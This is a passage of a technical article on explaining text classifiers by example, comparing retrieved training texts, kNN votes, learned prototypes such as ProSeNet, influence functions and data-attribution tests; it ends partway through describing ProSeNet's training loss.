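# Whole training sentences and learned prototypes as explanations of text classifiers

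## What it means to explain a text classification by example

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Most accurate classifiers today are neural networks, whose output depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters that people can't interpret as reasons. Many methods for explaining that output mark the input words that mattered most. Explanation by example instead shows the reader other texts, such as earlier negative reviews that resemble the one just classified as negative.

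Two kinds of systems produce such explanations. One searches the training set, the labelled texts from which the classifier learned, for texts close to the input and shows them unchanged. The other learns a small number of vectors, called prototypes, during training and compares each input with them to reach a decision. It attaches readable text to each prototype afterwards. Both can show a new review beside an old one, but they differ in what was used to compute the decision.

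### From a review to a label

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a system named ProSeNet, includes the example review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow". The encoder, a part of the model, turns this review into a vector called an embedding, typically a list of hundreds of numbers. A single number in the embedding rarely means anything that a person could name. Together, the numbers give the review a position, which matters because training adjusts the encoder until texts that belong together lie near each other.

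Two measures of nearness are common. Squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared differences between the corresponding numbers in two vectors. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. ProSeNet turns a squared distance d² into a similarity score, exp(−d²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In Ming and colleagues' example, the pizza review scores 0.69 (a squared distance of about 0.37) against a prototype shown to the reader as "good food but worst service", and 0.30 (about 1.2) against one shown as "service is really slow".

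A conventional neural classifier passes the embedding through a linear layer, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up a total for every class. The softmax function then converts the totals into probabilities. A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier finds the k training texts whose embeddings are closest to the input's and takes a vote among their labels, so it needs no such weights. A prototype classifier applies the linear layer to the input's similarities to the prototypes. For the pizza review, the two prototypes have weights of 2.1 and 1.1 towards "negative", so they contribute 0.69 × 2.1 ≈ 1.45 and 0.30 × 1.1 = 0.33. About four fifths of this evidence comes from the first prototype.

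When a system shows a "similar" text, what "similar" means depends on which encoder measured it and how that encoder was trained. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven general-purpose encoders from 2021 to 2026 on sentences with positive or negative sentiment. A simple linear classifier could predict sentiment from the embeddings with up to 91.3% accuracy, but two sentences of the same sentiment were on average only 0.003 to 0.064 closer in cosine similarity than two of opposite sentiment. "This film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" share a topic and grammar, which dominate the distance between them. In the encoders for which Moghadasi gives the figure, sentiment accounted for only 2.4% to 6.7% of the variation among embeddings. A small additional network, trained on 4,000 labelled sentences, made the gap between same-sentiment and opposite-sentiment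 pairs 7 to 61 times wider, but in its compact form it lowered scores on a benchmark of general similarity by 38 to 41 points. A search for the pizza review's neighbours with an off-the-shelf encoder could therefore easily return a review that praises fast service.

### Case-based reasoning and the prototype network

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by comparing it with earlier ones. Ming and colleagues give the examples of a physician who draws on past patients to make a diagnosis and a mechanic who recalls vehicles with the same symptoms. The kNN classifier does this most literally, by comparing each input with the entire training set. But the training set is too large for a person to look through, and two inputs may have no neighbours in common, which makes their explanations hard to compare. A small set of prototypes shared by all inputs avoids both problems, and a person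 can even edit the set.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, designed the network on which ProSeNet and several later text systems build. Their network classifies images. In the main experiment, an encoder compresses a 784-pixel picture of a handwritten digit into a vector of 40 numbers. A prototype layer holds 15 learned prototypes of the same length and computes the squared distance from the input's vector to each of them. A linear layer computes weighted sums of the 15 distances, and softmax converts these into probabilities for the ten digits. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the input images from their vectors. Afterwards, it can turn a prototype into a picture for people to inspect.

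The prototypes begin at random positions, and training moves them so as to reduce a sum of four penalties. One penalises wrong classifications and another penalises poor reconstructions. The remaining two shape the prototypes, where f(xᵢ) is the embedding of training example i, pⱼ is prototype j, and there are n examples and m prototypes:

R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖²

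R₁ pulls every prototype towards at least one training example, and R₂ pulls every training example towards at least one prototype. When Li and colleagues removed R₁ from a second model, which classified pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real cars. When they removed R₂, some prototypes came out nearly alike and the full set no longer covered the data. Even with R₁, a prototype does not have to coincide with a training example.

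On the digits, the network reached 99.22% accuracy, against 99.24% for a version with an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes. This 2017 result suggested that interpretability barely reduced accuracy on an easy task. The weights were also mostly readable. Because the prototype layer outputs distances, a prototype that matters for a class has a strongly negative weight for that class. For example, an image far from the prototype that looks like a 0 gets a much lower score for "0". One exception was a prototype whose decoded picture looked like a 2 but whose most negative weights were for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14), followed by 2 (−2.69), so someone who saw only the picture would have misjudged what the prototype did.

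### Why text resists the decoder

A decoded picture of a digit can be slightly wrong and still look like a digit, because pixels can take intermediate values, but there is no word halfway between "slow" and "friendly". Even for images, a decoded prototype need not look realistic, as Narayanan and Bergen (2024) point out in their review, *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*. Ming and colleagues left the decoder out of ProSeNet because it might not produce meaningful sequences and because training it takes a lot of computation. They used projection instead, which replaces each prototype with the embedding of the closest training text or fragment. In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) report in a footnote that the reconstruction penalty made training unstable, so they dropped it. Their system shows the training texts nearest to each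 prototype.

Ming and colleagues worried about what a decoder might do, and text decoders have improved since. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tried to recover passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from their embeddings alone. A decoder that wrote its answer in one pass got none exactly right. Their own method drafts a text, embeds the draft, compares the result with the target vector and revises. With up to 50 rounds and several candidates at a time, it recovered 92% of the passages word for word. It did much worse on longer passages, recovering 8% of those of about 81 tokens, though with a different encoder. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, ran the same method on newer commercial encoders with only five rounds and a single candidate. For the encoder that leaked most, they recovered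 24.5% of short general instructions and 47.4% of short health-related ones.

All these experiments start from the embedding of a real text, so that text is the correct answer. A learned prototype may lie at a point where the encoder places no text. A modern decoder could still generate a possibly fluent sentence for it, but to check how well the sentence matches the prototype, one would have to embed the sentence and measure the distance between the two.

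### Size, wording and role in the decision

Descriptions of these systems often do not distinguish between how large the example is, whether it is unaltered training text, and whether the classifier used it to make its decision.

| | Size | Unaltered training text? | Part in the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved training text in a kNN classifier | Any unit in the training set | Yes | Yes, through its vote |
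| Retrieved training text beside another classifier | Any unit in the training set | Yes | No |
| Learned prototype in its own classifier | Document, sentence or fragment | The vector has no wording; the displayed text may be | The vector, yes; the displayed text, not necessarily |
| Learned prototype in a model that imitates another | Document, sentence or fragment | As above | Only in the imitation |

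Retrieved examples and learned prototypes both vary in length, so length alone doesn't show which method produced an explanation. A kNN classifier can store whole reviews or single sentences, and a ProSeNet prototype can be a whole sequence or a fragment of one. ProtoSurE, from *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025), splits the input at its punctuation and compares each sentence separately, while *ProtoSiTex* (2025) works with parts of sentences. The choice of length matters for the pizza review because the whole sentence is mixed, but the part about service is plainly negative.

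The families differ more sharply in where their wording comes from. A retrieved training text is a sentence or document that somebody wrote, whereas a learned prototype consists of numbers and needs a further step to produce the text shown to the reader. That text may be a complete training example, a shortened one, or not a training text at all. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied the design of Li and colleagues to language models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. They deliberately left each prototype as the centre of a cluster instead of moving it onto a training example, and had another language model write a short name and description for it, mainly from the contexts that activate it and the words it makes more likely.

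It is easy to misjudge whether the examples shown as an explanation played a role in the decision. In a kNN classifier, the neighbours determine the label, and deleting them from the memory can change it. Neighbours can also be shown beside the output of an ordinary neural network, by looking up, after training, the training examples whose internal representations are closest to the input's. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes this practice and credits it to a 1999 proposal by Caruana and colleagues. These examples may have shaped the network during training, but looking them up has no effect on its output. The explanation is therefore post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the decision. A built-in explanation uses quantities from which the model computed its answer.

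Learned prototypes are usually built-in explanations, but only a prototype's vector is part of the classifier's computation. The text displayed for it lies some distance from that vector, called the mapping gap, unless projection has closed it. Some prototypes are not built into the model they explain. Wei and colleagues trained ProtoSurE, a separate prototype network, to reproduce the labels of a large language model. Its prototypes determine its own output but play no part in the language model's computation. The two models gave the same label to 89.58% of texts on average, so for about one text in ten the prototypes explain a decision that the language model did not make.

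### Faithfulness and simulatability

Li and colleagues argued for built-in explanation because post hoc methods can yield "conflicting yet convincing explanations" of a single classification, none of them correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

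An explanation can be useful and persuasive without containing any information about how the classifier works. An invented system shows this by highlighting random content words in the input when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the classifier when it is right and make better decisions. One could do the same with examples by showing relevant training reviews beside correct labels and irrelevant ones beside errors.

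Jacovi and Goldberg extend their suspicion to built-in explanations. Researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers many language models use to distribute influence among words, as showing the model's reasoning until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on this. Das and colleagues call ProtoTEx's explanations faithful by design because the prototypes feed directly into the final layer. That is a good argument about the prototype vectors, but it does not yet cover the sentences shown to users. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to lose some information, so they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, than whether it is faithful.

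Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had earlier proposed two tests of this without using the word. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different one. Lipton had used the term before Hase and Bansal, but more strictly, for a model simple enough that a person can work through every step of its calculation in reasonable time. A network with an opaque encoder and 15 well-chosen prototypes might meet Hase and Bansal's definition, although no neural encoder meets Lipton's.

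If a test shows people the pizza review with three neighbours all labelled "negative", the labels reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on texts other than the ones explained, and compared each person's accuracy in predicting the model's output before and after seeing the explanations. They also balanced the model's right and wrong outputs, so that participants could not succeed by judging the text correctly and ignoring the model. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped, so ratings could not replace the test.

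Even on a balanced test set, a language model standing in for the human participant can often predict the classifier's output without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models balanced sets on which always choosing the true label would score 50%. With only the task description and the class names, the models scored above 70% on several datasets, because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier when they attempted the task themselves. Adding explanations changed their answers little.

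## Retrieving whole training texts as explanations

A system that retrieves training texts has no mapping gap, because it shows the reader the same complete, human-written texts whose embeddings it compared with the input's. How much these texts influenced the label remains uncertain, and depends on whether the system chose the label by a vote among them or a program looked them up afterwards.

### Classifiers in which the neighbours vote

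A vote among neighbours works only if texts of the same class lie near each other, but general-purpose encoders tend to group texts by topic. *Task-Specific Embeddings for Ante-Hoc Explainable Text Classification* (Halder, Krapac and colleagues, 2022) trains an encoder to group them by class instead. ("Ante hoc" is another term for built-in.) The method, Class-driven Embedding Alignment (CEA), treats two texts as similar if they have the same label, regardless of topic. One of the paper's datasets sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. "Which one of the Great Lakes is entirely within U.S. territory?" and "What arch can you see from the Place de la Concorde?" both ask for a location. A general-purpose encoder gives them a cosine similarity of only 0.28, while CEA's training target for the pair is 1.

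Training works on pairs. In each pass through the n training texts, the program takes every text once and draws two partners for it at random, one with the same label and one with a different label. This gives 2n pairs out of the n(n−1)/2 possible ones, with new partners in every pass. The encoder is BERT, a language model from 2018. It turns the two texts into embeddings a and b, and the penalty for the pair is

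(y − cos(a, b))²

where the target y is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. At a cosine of 0.28, the two location questions incur a penalty of (1 − 0.28)² ≈ 0.52.

After training, the program embeds all the training texts with the encoder, scales each embedding to length 1 and stores them in an index. It embeds a new text in the same way and predicts its label by a vote among the k closest entries. For vectors a and b of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2cos(a, b), so the closest entries also have the highest cosine similarity.

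Halder and colleagues compared this classifier with the usual one, in which the same BERT model feeds a softmax layer. The accuracies below are averages over three training runs. The value of k is the one from 1 to 100 that did best on held-out data, and the last column is k times the average text length.

| Dataset | CEA with kNN | BERT with softmax | Best k | Words per text | Words in the full vote |
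|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6 (questions, 6 types) | 97.06% | 96.26% | 6 | 11 | 66 |
| TREC-50 (the same questions, 50 types) | 89.80% | 90.13% | 3 | 11 | 33 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 93.66% | 93.62% | 11 | 37 | 407 |
| DBpedia (14 topics) | 99.32% | 99.19% | 13 | 49 | 637 |
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 classes) | 93.14% | 92.86% | 21 | 190 | 3,990 |
| Yelp-full (reviews, 5 ratings) | 69.16% | 69.72% | 95 | 136 | 12,920 |

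The vote was more accurate on four datasets and less accurate on two, and the difference was never more than 0.8 percentage points. So in 2022, with BERT, using the neighbours' vote sacrificed almost no accuracy. The special training seems necessary, since a frozen general-purpose encoder with a softmax layer trained on top reached only 82.86% on TREC-6 and 58.31% on Yelp-full.

At its best, this kind of explanation can help readers spot errors in the dataset. The question "What is the sales tax in Minnesota?" is labeled as asking for an entity, but the classifier answered "number". Its four nearest training questions, all labeled "number", ask about a gas tax in California, the fine for having a dog on a beach, the worth of some bottle caps and the per-capita income of Colombia. Readers who see them will suspect that the dataset is wrong and the classifier right. These four questions are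 also enough to determine the classifier's answer, because with k = 6, four matching votes are a majority.

A second "error" in the same dataset, about the electrical output of Madrid, has four nearest neighbours, but these are just two questions that each occur twice in the training set and so get two votes each. An ordinary softmax classifier would not have revealed this duplication.

One can also test whether the stored texts determine the predictions by changing the index and leaving the encoder fixed. Halder and colleagues trained an encoder on AG News without any of the articles labelled "World". Accuracy on the full test set was 70.73%, since no stored article had the missing label. When they embedded the missing articles and added them to the index, with no further training, accuracy rose to 91.68%, close to the 93.56% of an encoder trained on all four topics. However, removing a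 training text from the index removes only its vote on the prediction, not its earlier influence on the encoder, which determines which texts are neighbours.

### How much of the vote a reader can see

When a classifier decides by vote, the complete explanation is the list of training texts that voted. For a short question, that list is 33 or 66 words long. For a film review it is about 4,000 words, which would take 17 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and for a Yelp review it is about 13,000 words, which would take 54 minutes. Nobody will read that much for one review, so a practical system has to show a selection, and three neighbours is a natural choice.

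On IMDB, three reviews account for only 3 of the 21 votes. All three could be negative and the other 18 could still make the prediction positive. To be certain of the outcome, a reader would need 11 reviews with the same label, or about 2,100 words. On Yelp-full, the three nearest reviews account for about 3% of the 95 votes, and because there are five possible ratings, one can win with as few as 20 votes. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023), which fits kNN and other simple classifiers to the embeddings from a neural network, describes the loss of fidelity from showing fewer examples as intentional, to avoid giving readers too much information. That is true, but showing fewer examples is also almost unavoidable with documents this long.

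Some of the loss is avoidable. A line such as "17 of 21 neighbours are negative" gives the exact vote and takes a second to read, although it is no longer an explanation by example. A designer could also cap k at three or five and accept any drop in accuracy, since Halder and colleagues chose k for accuracy alone.

Even the full list does not show why these texts came out nearest. CEA pushes the cosine of every pair of negative reviews towards 1, whatever they complain about. If training succeeded completely, all negative reviews would sit at a single point and the choice of the three nearest would be arbitrary. In practice, encoders keep some differences within a class. Halder and colleagues trained an encoder on six broad question types, then let the neighbours vote using fifty finer labels that the encoder had never seen. The results were right 84.6% of the time, so the neighbours evidently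 had more in common than the label used in training. But the training objective does not reward this extra similarity, which may be weaker for long reviews than for questions of eleven words.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) took networks trained in the ordinary way and replaced the softmax layer at prediction time with a vote among training sentences, following a method called Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. The method stores each training sentence's embeddings from every layer and finds the 75 nearest neighbours of a new sentence at each layer. Accuracy hardly changed. On sentences from film reviews, a recurrent network scored 86.6% with the vote and 86.7% without it. But in a network with five layers, showing every sentence that contributed to a prediction could mean showing up to 375 sentences, or about 7,500 words. Each sentence's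 vote is the label that the network predicted for it, which can differ from the label that people gave it.

Wallace and colleagues found no neighbours that people could interpret, either for the film reviews or for pairs of sentences from a second dataset. They instead used the share of neighbours that agree with the predicted class, which they call conformity, to measure how well the training data support a decision. To find which words mattered, they deleted one word at a time and measured how far conformity fell. This marked an average of 3.65 words per review sentence, compared with 5.79 when they used the network's own confidence, and fewer of the marked words were irrelevant. Although the training texts determined the output, the best explanation Wallace and colleagues could get from them was a set of highlighted words in the input. Their networks were not trained to arrange texts for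 a neighbour vote, which may be why CEA's neighbours are easier to interpret.

Adding a vote among neighbours on top of an existing network also creates a new classifier. *Wrapper Boxes* states that the neighbours explain the wrapper's inference, not that of the original network, which the wrapper is not meant to imitate. A company that kept its softmax classifier but showed customers the wrapper's neighbours would be explaining a different classifier's decisions, as with ProtoSurE.

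Mixed systems exist too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting k-NN for Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models*, compute the final probabilities as

P = λ·P(kNN) + (1 − λ)·P(model)

with λ between 0 and 1, so the neighbours contribute a known share. In one of their examples the language model alone slightly preferred "okay" to "good" for a sentence about the film *Elling*, by 0.50 to 0.46. With the neighbours mixed in, "good" won, which was correct. One can therefore say that the neighbours changed this label, which is more than most displays of examples can support. Two of the five were also enthusiastic or at least warm remarks about other films. Another was the sentence "You want to call domino's", with the label "okay", whose bearing on *Elling* is hard to see. The example comes from an experiment with only 16 training texts per class, where close matches are bound to be scarce.

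### Neighbours looked up after the decision

Most classifiers in use keep their softmax layer, and any neighbours shown with their labels come from a post hoc lookup, which takes little compute and works with any network.

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, built a system that merely looks up the neighbours for some inputs and lets them decide the label for others. Its task is natural language inference: given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the classifier has to say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The program stores the last hidden state of a trained BERT or RoBERTa model (a later variant of BERT) for every training pair. It rescales each number by its mean and standard deviation over the dataset, so that no single number dominates the distance.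 For a new pair it finds the k nearest stored states and gives neighbour i, at squared distance dᵢ, the weight

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the k neighbours. The probability of a label is the total weight of the neighbours that have it. The constant T sets how steeply influence falls with distance. With T = 1 and three neighbours at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3, the nearest gets 67% of the weight and the furthest 9%. Weighting of this kind would ease the problem of long explanations, because a few texts may carry most of the vote, and a system could state what share the displayed texts carry.

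The program uses the weighted vote only when the network's highest probability does not exceed a threshold. Otherwise it keeps the network's own answer. Rajani and colleagues tuned the threshold for each model and dataset, and for BERT it ranged from 0.53 to 0.95. The gains in accuracy were small, from 75.7% to 75.8% for BERT on one dataset and, at best, from 44.4% to 47.9% for RoBERTa on a deliberately difficult one. Because of the threshold, neighbours that look equally relevant can determine the answer for one input, where the network's highest probability is 60%, and have no part in it for another, where it is 99%. A reader can't distinguish these cases unless the system shows whether it used the neighbours.

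Rajani and colleagues tested whether the network learned its answers from the looked-up neighbours. From a training set of 1,666 sentence pairs, they removed the tenth that the lookup had returned most often, with k = 16, and retrained BERT from its starting point. Averaged over three runs, performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed a random tenth. When they went on to remove 30%, performance fell by a further 6%, compared with 4% for random removal.

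The result shows that the lookup finds texts that matter to the classifier as a whole. Rajani and colleagues conclude that a prediction for a specific input is highly correlated with the input's neighbours in the training set, which is more than the experiment shows. A text that is often retrieved as a neighbour is probably typical of a large group of texts, so removing 167 such texts would damage the classifier on many inputs, including those whose own neighbours all remain. Testing the conclusion for one input would require removing that input's neighbours, retraining, and comparing the change in its output with the change after removing equally many other texts with the same labels. This would have to be repeated for each input.

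The lookup is still useful for finding faults, because the neighbours need only suggest possible faults that somebody then checks by other means. BERT wrongly labelled one pair about a man in a white and an orange shirt as a contradiction. The nearest training pairs were full of colour words, and most of them were contradictions. This suggested that BERT had learned to associate colours with contradiction, and a separate method that weighs the words of the input supported this. In another experiment, Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a tenth of the training pairs, then collected the nearest neighbours whose label differed from the network's prediction. Of the pairs they collected, 84% were mislabelled, and these made up 73% of all the pairs they had mislabelled.

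### Choosing texts by their estimated effect

If the question is which training texts brought about an answer, closeness is only a stand-in. The direct method would be to leave out one text, retrain and look at the output again, and with 10,000 training texts that means training 10,000 times. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took from robust statistics a way to estimate the result without retraining. It starts from the gradient ∇L of a text. This is a list with one number for each parameter of the model, which gives the change in the model's loss (its error on the text) when that parameter moves slightly. The influence of training text z on the output for input x is then approximately

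influence(z, x) ≈ ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrain each parameter. The influence is positive if training on z moved the parameters in a direction that also lowers the loss on x, whether or not z resembles x. Removing z should then make the model less confident of its answer for x.

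The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that the model has been trained to that point. Networks such as BERT meet neither condition, so Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, checked the estimates by retraining. Computing the influences on one input took about ten minutes, even with eight of BERT's twelve layers frozen and 10,000 training texts. For each test input, they removed the 10% of the training set with the highest influence on that input. In sentiment classification, the model's confidence in its original answer fell by 6.00% on average, compared with 1.67% after random removal. In natural language inference, it fell by 11.62%, while random removal left it almost unchanged (+0.13%).

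Because the removed texts differ from input to input, this is evidence about single predictions, which the test by Rajani and colleagues did not provide. But each removal took out a thousand texts, so the 6% shift is only weak evidence for an explanation that shows three. The comparison with random removal may also make the method look better than it is. In the one example that Han and colleagues print in full, every supporting text has the predicted label and every opposing text has the other one. If this holds generally, removing the supporting texts leaves the predicted class with fewer training texts, which would lower confidence in that class for almost any input. Removing random texts with the predicted label would have been a stricter control.

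That example also shows how influential texts differ from neighbours. The input has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager", and the model correctly predicts entailment. The training pair that most supports this prediction has "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. Another pairs "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". In both pairs, as in the input, the premise and hypothesis use nearly the same words, though a reader who expected sentences similar to the input would take the result for a malfunction. Han and colleagues suspect that BERT relied on this word overlap and had not learned how active and passive sentences relate. Testing that suspicion takes some skill, and they caution that a pattern among influential texts does not prove that the model used it.

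### What similarity tests can establish

There are many ways to rank the training texts for an input, and they give different results. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that simple retrieval and gradient-based methods return different texts, but that the texts from simple retrieval had similarly desirable properties. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed three minimum requirements for choosing among the rankings.

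A ranking of training texts should depend on the model, so it should change when a randomly initialised network replaces the trained one. The top-ranked text should have the label that the model predicted. Otherwise, the explanation is like saying that a picture shows a cat because a similar picture shows a dog. The top text should also match the input in finer detail. When a model is trained on two large classes made by randomly merging the original ones, the top text should still come from the input's original class. The figures below are for AG News headlines and a small recurrent network with 27,000 parameters.

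| Ranking by | Correlation with the ranking from a random network | Top text has the predicted label | All of the top ten do | Top text has the same original topic after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the raw inputs | 1.00 | 47% | 1% | 49% |
| Cosine of last-layer embeddings | 0.07 | 85% | 51% | 54% |
| Influence function | 0.03 | 24% | 0% | 25% |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 65% |

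The second row is the kind of lookup that Rajani and colleagues use. It depends on the network, as it should, and the top text usually has the right label. But in the last column, the lookup scores only 54%. If each merged class contains two of the four topics, choosing at random among texts with the correct merged label would give 50%. By its last layer, this network had lost most of the information that distinguishes the topics within a class, so the "most similar" headline had little in common with the input beyond the label. For the headline "kerry widens lead in california, poll finds", which the network correctly classified as world news, the nearest training headline was about a hurricane approaching the Bahamas and had the label "Sci/Tech". The cosine of gradients picked a headline about a poll on Bush and Kerry. On the question dataset TREC, where wording is a better clue to the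 class, even the raw inputs matched the original class 82% of the time, slightly more often than the cosine of gradients (81%).

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients. Its perfect score for labels, however, comes largely from the way it works. They show that for a linear classifier with softmax, the measure splits into two factors:

cos(∇L(z), ∇L(x)) = cos(r, r′) · cos(z, x)

The second factor compares the inputs. In the first factor, r is the predicted probabilities for z with 1 subtracted at z's label, and r′ is the same for x, using the predicted label. With two classes, r is a positive multiple of either (−1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on the label, so the first factor is 1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. If any text with the predicted label has a positive cosine with the input, a text with the other label can rank first only if its own cosine with the input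 is negative. A search restricted to texts with the predicted label would pass the same test without providing any evidence about the model.

Such a restriction can exclude the most informative neighbour, which may have the "wrong" label, as it did when Rajani and colleagues searched for mislabelled data. Hanawa and colleagues say that the two label tests assess plausibility. Only the comparison with a random network assesses faithfulness, and it rules out only rankings that ignore the model.

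Influence functions do badly in the table because the formula multiplies gradients without correcting for their length, and a few training texts have very long gradients. In their experiments with images, Hanawa and colleagues found that a few such training examples ranked highest for many inputs, whatever the class. The headlines show the same tendency. For the Kerry headline, the text ranked most influential was a sports item about the death of a Greek judoka. That item is a poor explanation by similarity, but the influence estimate may still be correct, since an odd training text can have a large effect. Only retraining the model would show whether this one did.

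### Tests in which the source is known

A cleaner test is to teach a model something it can have learned from only a few known documents and see whether the ranking finds them. In one experiment in *DATE-LM* (2025), a language model's training data contain planted falsehoods, such as that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. The researchers removed the ten highest-ranked texts for each falsehood, retrained the model, and counted how often it still gave the false answer. Rankings from attribution methods, which estimate the effect of training texts, reduced false answers more than simpler baselines did. A person could read ten texts, so this comes much closer to testing an actual explanation than removing a thousand does.

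Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, varied the conditions one at a time. They trained the four-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented functions and rules that occur nowhere else, then asked questions in a form that no training document had used. Each fact had N supporting documents, and a method's score was the share of these that it ranked among its top N texts. Looking up the nearest last-layer representations did poorly in every setting. Matching words with BM25, a standard search formula, did well throughout because each invented function had a unique name. The gradient methods' scores depended on how many documents supported each fact. TRAK, one of the two best gradient methods, found about 90% of the sources when each fact had a single document and under 10% when it had fifty. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated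 the form of the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. If a model gives the correct word a probability of p, the usual loss multiplies that word's gradient by 1 − p. A model that has learned a fact well predicts it with p close to 1, so the words that state the fact contribute almost nothing to the calculation. Dropping the factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring words of each document raised one method's score from 0.01 to 1.00 in a setting with fifty documents per fact. On an older benchmark of real facts, retraining without the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% when TRAK used the usual loss and by 40% when it used the loss without the factor.

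The same factor helps to explain the earlier results on headlines. A classifier's training text has one label and therefore one factor of 1 − p, which scales the whole gradient. Texts that the model has learned well get short gradients, while texts it fits poorly get long ones and dominate the influence scores. Taking the cosine cancels the factor. In a document of many words, each word has its own factor, and the cosine can't cancel them all. This is probably part of why the cosine of gradients, Hanawa and colleagues' first choice, was among the methods that scored below 0.35 in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

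These experiments trace facts with one-word answers. A sentiment label is a different kind of thing to learn and should, if anything, be harder to trace. Most methods failed with just fifty documents per fact, while the IMDB classifier learned what a negative review is from 12,500 examples and probably didn't need any particular one. If a system shows a retrieved review beside such a classifier's output, the evidence supports the caption "the network places this text near yours", but not "the network gave this answer because of this text".

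## ProSeNet: learned prototypes replaced by training sequences

During training, ProSeNet repeatedly overwrites its prototypes with the embeddings of training texts. It computes its output only from the input's similarities to these prototypes, so the examples do produce the answer. Ming and colleagues designed the system for sequences in general and tested it on Yelp restaurant reviews, fault codes logged by cars, proteins and heartbeats. Some of its features suit the last three better than they suit sentences.

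### From words to a score

ProSeNet's encoder is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent neural network. It reads a review one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, after each word. The hidden state after the last word is the embedding. Learned gates control how much of the old state each update keeps, so an early "but" can still affect the embedding. In the bidirectional form, a second LSTM reads the text backwards.

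The prototype layer holds k vectors of the same length as the embedding e. For each prototype pᵢ it computes

dᵢ² = ‖e − pᵢ‖² and aᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²)

Li and colleagues used raw distances, so the prototypes least like the input supplied the largest numbers. With the exponential, the most similar prototypes supply the largest numbers instead. The similarity is 0.05 at a squared distance of 3 and below 0.01 at 5.

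The linear layer then adds up a total for each class c,

z_c = Σᵢ w_cᵢ · aᵢ

and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. ProSeNet does not allow negative weights, so a prototype can add to a class's total but never subtract from it. Because no similarity exceeds 1, the weight is also the most that a prototype can ever contribute, which it does when the input's embedding coincides with it. The explanation for the pizza review shows the similarity and weight of both displayed prototypes, so a reader can check their total for "negative" with a calculator: 0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1 = 1.78. The similarities are also open to a rough check by eye. "Good food but worst service" turns from praise to complaint just as the review does, while "service is really slow" has only the complaint, so it makes sense that the first scores higher.

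The reader cannot check the part of the sum that the display omits. If every other contribution were zero, softmax would give "negative" a probability of 86%. But a two-class Yelp model starts with 100 prototypes. If the other 98 each had a similarity of 0.02 to the review and a weight of 1 towards "positive", each contribution would seem too small to show, but together they would add 1.96 to "positive" and change the label. Real weights are unlikely to be so one-sided, but the display could let readers check by printing the full total for each class beside the two examples.

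### What the training penalises

Training minimises a sum of five terms:

Loss = CE + λc·Rc + λe·Re + λd·Rd + λ₁·‖W‖₁

The cross-entropy, CE, penalises wrong classifications. The other four terms, weighted by the constants λ, make the prototypes easier to interpret.

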